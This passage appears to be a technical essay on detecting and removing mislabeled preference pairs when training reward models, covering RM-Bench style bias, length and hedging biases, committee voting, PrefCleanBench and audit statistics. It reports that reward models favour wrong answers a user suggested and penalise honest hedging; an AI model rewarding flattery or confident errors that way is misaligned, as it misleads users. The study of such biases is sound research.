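*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can separate style from substance. For each of about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, it has a better and a worse response, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The better response has the richer style in the three easy comparisons, the same style in the three normal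 ones, and the plainer style in the three hard ones, so a model that relies on style gets the hard ones wrong.

For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding another clause to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The table shows accuracies from the original study, from Liu and colleagues' work on Skywork-Reward-V2, and from *Patterning in Practice*. Random guessing would score 50%.

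| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, best on average in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2026, trained on an older Skywork dataset | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same model with flipped pairs added | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

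The best reward models now handle the hard comparisons well, but this depends on their training data as well as their age. The Gemma model from 2026 does slightly worse than the leading model of 2024. Another Gemma-based reward model, in *SteerRM* (2026), scored 39.1% on the hard split, and 44.8% after a correction for formatting bias. The base model matters too, since Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size scored 16 points apart after training on the same curated pairs.

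*When Data is the Algorithm* used FsfairX to remove contradicted pairs, and that model's scores are fairly close to those of the invented model above. Suppose FsfairX filtered 2,000 pairs, half like the easy comparisons and half like the hard ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. The overall error rate would fall to 6%, but it would rise to 13% among pairs whose plainer response is better, and 67% of the remaining labels would favor the richer style. If the last model in the table did the filtering instead, the error rate would be below 1% in both groups, and 51% of the remaining labels would favor the richer style. RM-Bench's responses differ in small details, so FsfairX would probably cause less distortion in a dataset whose responses differ more obviously.

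### Length bias in the other direction

Correcting a preference for long responses can produce the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a verbose correct answer (477), and the models compared the incorrect answer with each correct one. An older model, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose than when it was concise. Fein and colleagues link the newer models' results to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

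The Llama 3.1 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 is one of these overcorrected models, even though it scores 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard split. As a filter for math data, it might discard correct labels that favor a long derivation. But a filter's bias can change direction from one kind of prompt to another. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, which has more varied responses, the model's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27.

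Galatolo and Beloucif found a similar dependence on the dataset. They used small classifiers to label up to 50,000 pairs, so any bias in a classifier would spread to the whole dataset. The classifiers' errors were concentrated on pairs with responses of similar length in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, but were associated with differences in length in Nectar, a third preference dataset.

Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that the length-matched pairs are the most subjective, which would make them difficult for any model. The classifiers may also have relied on length and had little other information to use when the lengths matched. The Nectar errors are consistent with a classifier misled by length, though Galatolo and Beloucif attribute them to the dataset. They propose training on a length-controlled subset when lengths are very unequal, but did not test this. Keeping only the classifier's confident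 labels barely improved precision, so a confidence threshold would not have solved the problem.

### Hedging, agreement and familiar styles

Other biases affect labels that developers particularly want to keep. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. A filter with this bias would tend to remove labels that reward honesty about uncertainty, such as the one in Anthropic's pair about presidential elections.

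The models also favored agreement with the user. On questions that a model otherwise answered correctly, it preferred a wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time if the user had suggested it. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

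The evidence that reward models score their own output higher is weaker. To look for a related effect, Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. For ten language models, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some with absolute values between 0.2 and 0.4. These correlations could partly reflect quality, because some language models write better responses than others. Fein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher.

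*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, measured self-preference by comparing how often a model chose its own responses with how often the reference labels favored them. It concluded that self-preference was not a dominant source of noise in its data. If the model checking the pairs wrote some of the responses, a developer can make the same comparison on a small human-labeled sample or switch to a model that wrote none of them.

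### Why more votes don't remove a shared error

A majority vote corrects a model's mistake when most of the other models get that pair right. If they all favor long responses, the vote confirms the mistake and can even make the bias worse. Suppose five models each have the accuracies from the length example, 95% and 40%, and make their errors independently. The majority is then right on 99.9% of the pairs where the longer response is better, but on only 32% of those where the shorter one is better. After removing the pairs whose labels the majority contradicts, 77% of the remaining labels would favor the longer response, compared with 71% when a single model does the filtering. Among the remaining pairs where the shorter response is better, 19% would be mislabeled, compared with 14% for a single model.

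The early evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?*, in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, and compared committees of reward models from different pretraining runs with committees from a single run. Each committee picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the starting model's output. The picks won 90% of the time with committees from different pretraining runs, 87.3% with committees from a single run, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

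Neither kind of committee helped when all its members made the same error. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against a committee with separately pretrained members, roughly half of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length. A filter should do less damage, because it scores only responses already in the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning steers the model toward responses that the committee overrates. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues' ten reward models, which differed only in data order, are more like the committees whose members shared a pretraining run.

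Newer work puts a number on the overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that M correlated ones are worth is

M / (1 + (M − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges this gives 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. As M grows, the result approaches 1 / ρ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

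Choosing models from different families only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues also found more overlap among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of language model judges correlate with those of a cheaper type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper judges.

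These studies count errors against reference labels, so some of the overlap may come from labels that are wrong or disputable. RM-Bench gives more direct evidence of a shared bias, because it is built so that the better response in each pair is known. Of the 20 best models in the original study, which came from many developers, 19 did better on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones.

Picking a committee of reward models from a leaderboard, as Yeh and Li did, doesn't guarantee variety. Liu and colleagues reported that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A model trained only on human-checked pairs, like their gold model, is a better addition than another leaderboard model. It helps most to choose members by their accuracy on pairs where the suspected bias favors the wrong answer, because a model that is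 usually wrong on those pairs makes the vote worse.

### Checking what a filter keeps

Leaving every disputed pair in the dataset is risky. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn superficial cues such as text format. They say this result is under-studied, but it suggests that both noise and careless cleaning can strengthen a style bias.

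Comparing keep rates is the easiest check, because it needs no new labels. In the length example, the filter keeps 91.5% of the labels that favor the longer response and 36.5% of those that favor the shorter one, a difference of 55 percentage points. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the same difference to measure length bias in judges. It also shows how overall accuracy can hide a bias. Judges were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but barely better than guessing when it was wrong in half of them.

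A gap in keep rates doesn't prove that the filter is biased. If hurried annotators chose long responses without reading them, a good filter would remove more of the labels that favor longer responses. To check for bias, someone has to read a sample of the removed pairs from each side. In the example, 47% of the removed labels favoring the longer response were wrong, compared with 15% of those favoring the shorter one. A sample of 100 from each side would easily show that difference.

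The same comparison works for topics and groups of annotators. Galatolo and Beloucif give a reason to check annotator groups. They grouped PRISM's annotators by location and age and compared language models' average representations of the responses each group chose and rejected. The two averages were clearly apart in a pretrained model, but much closer or indistinguishable after standard alignment training. They conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those used in the models' training. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the models' representations, not their judgments. Keep rates are also imprecise for small groups. With 200 pairs and a true rate of 60%, the measured rate can easily be off by 7 points.

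### Reviewing disagreements

Having people relabel the disputed pairs preserves evidence that removal would discard. Suppose reviewers who are right 95% of the time relabel all 720 disputed pairs in the example. The overall error rate is 5%, the same as after removal, but all 2,000 pairs remain and only 54% of the labels favor the longer response.

However, the reviewers have to be very accurate. Of the 580 disputed labels in the shorter-is-better group, 93% were already right, so reviewers who are right 90% of the time would raise that group's error rate from 10% to 12%. Changing a label only when two such reviewers independently reject it would lower the rate to 7%.

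Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors the model shares with the annotators. Among the 1,280 pairs on which they agree, 60 of the 915 labels favoring the longer response are wrong, compared with 5 of the 365 favoring the shorter one. Checking a random sample of agreements from each group would reveal this imbalance. Without that step, nearly all the errors left in the agreed pairs would favor the longer response.

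### Protecting counterexamples

A developer can also exempt some pairs from the filter, such as human-checked pairs in which a short answer beats a long one or an answer that admits uncertainty beats a confident mistake. People should choose these pairs, since a biased model would pick the wrong ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes generating contrastive pairs that penalize a known bias, so the developer doesn't have to find enough natural ones.

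A small protected set can't offset a strongly biased filter. Adding 50 pairs in which the shorter response is better to the 1,280 in the example would only lower the share of labels favoring the longer response from 71% to 69%. Restoring an even split would take 550 such pairs, slightly more than the 540 correct ones the filter had removed, so it would make more sense to replace the filter.

Forcing an even split is also risky, because long responses are often better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which balancing the training data by length weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can make a model rely more on another feature correlated with it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time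 Intervention* (2026), existing corrections for length consistently improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split and lowered it on the easy split.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet use counterexamples to weight every pair in the training set. Their method, patterning, estimates how slightly increasing each pair's weight would change the reward model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. It then computes weights that should improve results on the hard comparisons and worsen them on the easy ones, and flips the labels of the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights. A pair's weight therefore depends on how it affects the bias, not directly on whether the model agrees with its label.

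Retraining the Gemma model with these weights raised its accuracy on the hard split from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered it on the easy split from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on the normal split hardly changed, at 69.1%. Much of the loss on the easy split was to be expected, since a model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, so the gain is probably smaller elsewhere. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

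On harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the weights lowered accuracy on the normal comparisons from 92% to 75%, even though the styles matched. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced the drop to the 2,112 training pairs, about 3% of the total, in which the rejected response is a short refusal, and confirmed this by experiment. These pairs look like evidence that longer is better, but they also teach the model not to refuse reasonable requests.

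## Testing whether cleaning helped

Wang, Donoway and Murfet noticed the damage from short refusals only because they looked at one kind of prompt separately. An average score can hide such damage. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to wrong labels, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of whether cleaning worked.

### PrefCleanBench

PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, compares 13 cleaning methods under one training setup. The methods choose pairs in five ways:

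- GPT-4o scores both responses and checks the label.
- Eight trained models supply reward margins, and the filter flags the lowest share (the "reward gap").
- Six public reward models vote, and the filter flags a pair if a majority of them, or all six, contradict the label.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict each response, a quantity known as instruction-following difficulty.
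- Tags describe what each prompt asks for, and the method keeps pairs with complex or varied prompts.

Most of the filters come in two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. The tag methods only select pairs and don't use the labels.

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets, with between 8,677 and 160,800 training pairs, and trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO for one pass. They compared each model with one trained on the uncleaned data. GPT-4o scored both models' responses to 200 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data scored at least as high as the other. A reward model not used in the cleaning also scored the responses, which gives the average reward. The appendix repeats the average reward measurement with two more reward models.

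These are the average rewards for Anthropic-HH. The scales differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Treatment | Main judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 0.656 | −4.96 |
| Reward gap, removal | 6.33 | 0.662 | −4.82 |
| Reward gap, flipping | 5.25 | 0.624 | −5.17 |
| Majority vote, removal | 7.29 | 0.707 | −4.65 |
| Majority vote, flipping | 7.01 | 0.693 | −4.74 |

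All three judges ranked the five treatments in the same order. Across the four datasets, the second and third judges preferred removal to flipping in 30 of 40 comparisons between versions of the same filter. All ten exceptions involved the reward gap or the unanimous vote.

The choice of treatment mattered far more on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses to harmful prompts. Removing pairs by majority vote raised the main judge's average score from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.18.

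### Where cleaning did not help

The next table shows the main judge's averages for the two removal methods on every dataset. For the reward gap, it gives the results of removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the pairs.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Reward gap, 10 / 20 / 30 / 40% | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.14 / 5.93 / 6.33 / 6.06 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 / 3.89 / 3.84 / 3.73 | 4.25 |
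| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 / 6.48 / 5.88 / 5.87 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 / 6.53 / 6.40 / 6.54 | 6.83 |

Reward-gap removal made results on UltraFeedback worse at every share removed, and larger shares did more harm. The dataset's labels come from GPT-4's scores, not from hurried annotators, so there may have been less to clean. The second judge scored all 13 cleaning methods below no cleaning on UltraFeedback. On HelpSteer2, the second and third judges scored ten of the 13 below no cleaning.

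Unanimous voting produced the strangest result. Any pair that all six models reject is also rejected by a majority, so the unanimous list should be a subset of the majority list. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the unanimous list lowered the second judge's average from 0.670 to 0.580, while removing the larger majority list raised it to 0.748. Flipping the unanimous list gave 0.574, almost the same as removing it. The third judge's scores follow the same pattern. Yeh and Li offer no explanation. The effect could be real, but a faulty training run or a mixed-up data file could also explain it, and repeating the run would be the first thing to try.

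### How far to trust the scores

The win-tie rate is easy to misread because it counts ties as successes. If two models are equally good and tie on a share t of the prompts, the expected rate is

t + (1 − t) / 2

With 30% ties, cleaning that changes nothing would have a win-tie rate of 65%, yet Yeh and Li treat any rate above 50% as a success. They tested two removal methods on each of the four datasets, removing four different shares of the data, for a total of 32 settings. The win-tie rate was above 50% in 30 settings, but in 15 of those the average reward was lower than without cleaning.

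With only 200 prompts, a rate of 65% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. Most of the differences between methods are smaller than that.

Another problem is that the score depends on the share of pairs removed. The 6.33 for reward-gap removal on Anthropic-HH is the best of four results, whose mean is 6.12. On the other three datasets, the mean score for reward-gap removal is lower than the score for no cleaning. On Anthropic-HH, removing 20% of the pairs scored worse than removing none, while removing 10% or 30% scored better. A real effect is unlikely to alternate like that, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 may be chance. The benchmark reports one score per setting and no spread across repeated runs.

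The judges are not fully independent of the filters either. The committee that votes on labels includes a reward model from the QRM series, and the second judge is another QRM model. Many other leaderboard reward models are also closely related, so a model trained on pairs the committee accepts may score well with a related judge even if people don't prefer its responses. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones for majority-vote removal and reported high agreement, but on only 50 prompts.

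The benchmark includes no method that removes pairs at random, so it can't separate the effect of removing bad pairs from the effect of training on fewer pairs. With one pass through the data, a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, so the model stays closer to its starting point.

Much of the benefit of cleaning may come from which prompts remain. One tag method, which kept pairs with complex prompts without checking any labels, raised the average reward on Anthropic-HH from 6.00 to 6.72, more than half the gain from majority voting. Its win-tie rate was 76%, against 70.5% for majority voting.

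Majority-vote removal still looks useful. Its win-tie rates on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF were 70.5% and 77%. Two equally good models would get these rates only if GPT-4o called ties on about 41% and 54% of the prompts. The method also raised the average reward in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms. One of the two failures was severe. With an algorithm called CPO, the average reward on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.9 to 4.3, although the win-tie rate was 70.5%.

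The gains were less consistent with other base models. Across four of them, ranging from 1 to 7 billion parameters, removing pairs by majority vote raised the average reward in all eight tests on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

The most basic limit, which Yeh and Li acknowledge, is that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. The benchmark measures the trained models and can't show how many errors a filter caught or how many good pairs it discarded.

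### Why flipping helped in other studies

Yeh and Li conclude that removal generally works better than flipping, whereas three studies described earlier report gains from flipping. The conflict is partly explained by the baselines, since Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared flipping with leaving the labels alone, not with removal. In PrefCleanBench, majority-vote flipping also beats leaving the labels alone on Anthropic-HH, with 7.01 against 6.00, but it does worse than removal.

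Of the three, only Liu and colleagues found flipping better than removal. Their flips came from reward models grounded in carefully verified human labels, and people who checked a sample of the flips agreed with 92% of them. Nobody checked the flips in PrefCleanBench. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment without human guidance, flipping added almost nothing, a result much closer to Yeh and Li's.

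The studies also flipped different pairs. Wang and colleagues flipped only pairs from the fifth of Anthropic-HH with the lowest mean margins, where errors are most concentrated. Xu and colleagues flipped every pair with a negative margin, about a quarter of the dataset. Yeh and Li's reward-gap filter flags a fixed share of pairs. If the version that flips labels used the same 30% share that worked best for removal, it would have reversed some labels that the scoring models supported, which could explain the drop to 5.25.

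In PKU-SafeRLHF, removing a list of suspect pairs can help while flipping the labels of the same pairs can hurt. This would happen if 35% of the listed pairs were mislabeled, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. Removing them would lower the share of wrong labels, but flipping them would corrupt more labels than it corrected, because fewer than half of them were wrong. A list full of pairs in which both responses are harmful would produce the same pattern, because flipping can't repair those pairs.

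The kind of training may also matter, though it can't be the main explanation. Liu and colleagues trained reward models, which only rank responses, whereas DPO changes the model that generates them. But Xu and colleagues also used DPO and still saw a gain.

In short, the case for flipping depends on the precision of one particular list, and a developer can measure that.

### Injecting known flips

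To count a filter's mistakes, one needs pairs whose correct labels are known. The usual way to get them is to flip some labels on purpose:

1. Have people check a random sample of pairs and keep those whose labels are clearly right.
2. Flip a known share of these and return the whole sample to the dataset.
3. Run the complete cleaning procedure, including the training of any scoring models.
4. Count how many flipped pairs the filter flags (its recall) and how many of the flags in the sample fall on flipped pairs (its precision).

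The pairs need to be checked before their labels are flipped. Otherwise, flipping corrects some labels that were already wrong, and any original errors the filter finds are counted as false alarms. The model must be trained after the flips, because a model trained before them has learned the right labels for those pairs.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are flipped. If the filter flags 150 of the flipped pairs and 160 of the 800 correct ones, its recall is 75% and its precision is 48%. With only 50 flipped pairs and the same filter, precision would fall to about 16%. The measured precision therefore applies only to the noise rate the tester chose. Recall and the share of correct pairs flagged, here 20%, depend less on that rate.

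If a method lowers weights without flagging pairs, one can measure what share of the lost weight came from flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues found that this share was 26 to 51% for RW-DPO, or 1.7 to 2.6 times what it would be if the loss were spread evenly across all pairs.

Random flips are easier to find than real mistakes. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared several kinds of error in a set of tweets whose words were labeled by part of speech. To create realistic human errors, they replaced some final labels with ones that a dissenting annotator had chosen. At a noise rate of 5%, the random errors stood out by their high losses, while the losses of the human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. Errors that crowd workers confirmed in a set of film reviews behaved like the human errors.

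Results on image data are similar. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for standard sets of photographs and found that people's errors depend on what is in the image, and that training methods perform quite differently on these errors than on artificial ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) proposes imitating this dependence by generating errors within clusters of similar examples.

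Artificial errors may also hide differences between filters, though the evidence for this is weak. In *Clean or Annotate* (2021), eight cleaning methods performed about equally well on a text dataset with artificial noise, but the standard deviation of their scores was 0.28, only slightly less than the 0.34 on the real annotations.

For preference pairs with several votes each, a tester can follow Chong and colleagues and replace the majority label with a dissenting vote. Some of these dissents will be sincere, so a filter that misses them hasn't necessarily failed. If each pair has only one vote, the tester can flip labels according to a rule. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) selects pairs to flip by response length, creating a bias toward shorter responses, and tests its training method on both these and random flips. It makes sense to test a filter on both kinds too. A filter that catches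 80% of random flips but only 30% of length-based ones will probably miss the habitual mistakes that do the most harm.

Developers need to test both how well a method detects bad pairs and how well the trained model performs, because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in their data and scored how well PLC-DPO separated flipped pairs from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Extending the initial period of ordinary training from 7% to 30% of the run barely changed this score, from 0.731 to 0.734, but raised the average over three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6.

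### Auditing the flagged and unflagged pairs

Injected label flips measure how a filter handles artificial errors. To measure how it handles the errors already in the dataset, people have to read some of the pairs. This audit needs random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs, mixed so that reviewers can't tell which is which.

Suppose reviewers find 240 errors in 400 flagged pairs. The precision is 60%, and its margin of error is

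1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 400) = 0.048

or about 5 points in either direction. A sample of 100 would give a margin of about 10 points, and 1,600 would give 2.4. These figures hold however large the dataset is, provided the sample is random. The first 400 pairs on a list sorted by margin would make the filter look much better than it is.

Suppose reviewers also find errors in 40 of 400 unflagged pairs, or 10%, give or take 3 points. If the filter flags a fifth of the dataset, the flagged errors make up 0.2 × 60% = 12% of all pairs and the missed errors make up 0.8 × 10% = 8%. The noise rate is then 20%, and the filter catches 60% of the errors, which is its recall. Recall is less certain than precision because the unflagged group is four times as large and each error in its sample represents more errors in the full dataset. The margin on the unflagged sample alone means recall could be anywhere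 from 54% to 68%.

These are the same rates as in the earlier example that compared removal with flipping, so the right treatment is again removal.

Reviewers' mistakes matter much more in the unflagged sample. If reviewers err on one pair in twenty, the formula given earlier for correcting disagreement rates in noise estimates changes the observed 60% among flagged pairs to 61% and the observed 10% among unflagged pairs to 6%, which raises recall from 60% to 73%. If they err on one pair in ten, the corrected error rate among unflagged pairs is zero. So it is worth having at least two people judge each pair and a third settle any disagreement. At the prices Liu and colleagues estimated, two judgments on each of 800 pairs would cost between $160 and $1,120, plus the cost of the third opinions.

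The rules for counting errors can change the result just as much. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier audit of film and product reviews that confident learning had flagged. They added stricter controls because the original protocol had let careless workers through. In both audits, five workers judged each item, and the original label counted as an error unless at least three of them confirmed it.

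| Audit | Film reviews, errors among flagged | Product reviews, errors among flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 55% | 73% |
| Stricter protocol | 41% | 51% |

Much of the apparent precision in the original audit came from items on which the workers could not agree. The rule counted these as errors, so careless answers made the filter look better. The number of items for which a majority agreed on a different label rose from 173 to 183 for films and from 302 to 357 for products.

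An audit of preference pairs can separate reversed labels from near ties and pairs of bad responses by letting reviewers choose "about equal" or "both bad" as well as either response, and by counting these answers separately. The counts also affect how to treat the flagged pairs. A flagged list with 45% reversed labels, 30% near ties and 25% correct labels is suitable for flipping, although fewer than half of the labels are wrong. If the 30% are instead pairs with two bad responses, removal is better.

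### Comparing the trained models

The last test is to train on the cleaned data and see whether the model improves. The developer should compare this model with one trained on the uncleaned data and with others trained after removing the same number of pairs at random. Several random removals are better than one, because the spread between their scores indicates how much scores vary by chance. If the model scores 6.0 with the uncleaned data, 5.9, 6.2 and 6.3 after three random removals, and 6.3 after filtering, there is no evidence that the filter helped.

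Xu and colleagues tested their selection of pairs for human labeling against a random control. On HH-RLHF, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of comparisons with the model before preference training. Adding human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised this to 52.5%, and RLTHF, which used the same number of human labels on selected pairs, reached 58.1%. Without the random control, the whole 8.9-point gain would have been attributed to RLTHF, although 3.3 points came from having some human labels at all.

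Models trained on each version of the dataset should get the same number of training steps, even if that means more passes through the smaller versions. The developer should also use one set of prompts to choose what share of pairs to remove, and report the result on another set.

A dataset's own held-out labels are a risky test because they contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. When Chong and colleagues added the hardest human-like errors to both the training and test data, accuracy appeared to rise with the noise, while accuracy on the correct labels fell. The model was learning the annotators' mistakes, and the test labels counted those mistakes as correct. Cleaning the test set with the same filter as the training set biases the test in the other direction, because a model trained on the filter's choices will agree with them. Test labels that people have checked avoid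 both problems.

A higher reward model score isn't enough to show that cleaning helped. Two reward models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 94.3 and 93.4 on RewardBench. When they used each to train the same Llama model with reinforcement learning, the version trained with the lower-scoring reward model did better on four chat benchmarks, averaging 38.2 against 34.4.

The judge that compares the final responses should have no connection to the filter. If a committee of public reward models chose the pairs, a language model from a different family is a better judge than another public reward model, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o agreed with human choices 74% of the time. It helps to report wins, ties and losses separately, or to count each tie as half a win so that 50% means no difference. Measuring a win rate to within 3 percentage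 points takes about 1,100 prompts.

The developer should break down the audit, the model comparison and the keep rates described earlier by topic, response length and any other feature that the filter might favor. In the audit above, if 300 of the 400 flagged labels favor the shorter response and 100 favor the longer one, the 240 errors could be split into 220 and 20. Precision would then be 73% in the first group and 20% in the second, which is no better than picking pairs at random from a dataset with 20% wrong labels. Removing only the flagged pairs whose labels favor the shorter response would keep most of the benefit. Small groups need their own samples, because dividing 400 pairs evenly among eight topics leaves 50 for each, and a precision of 60% would then have a margin of error of 14 points.
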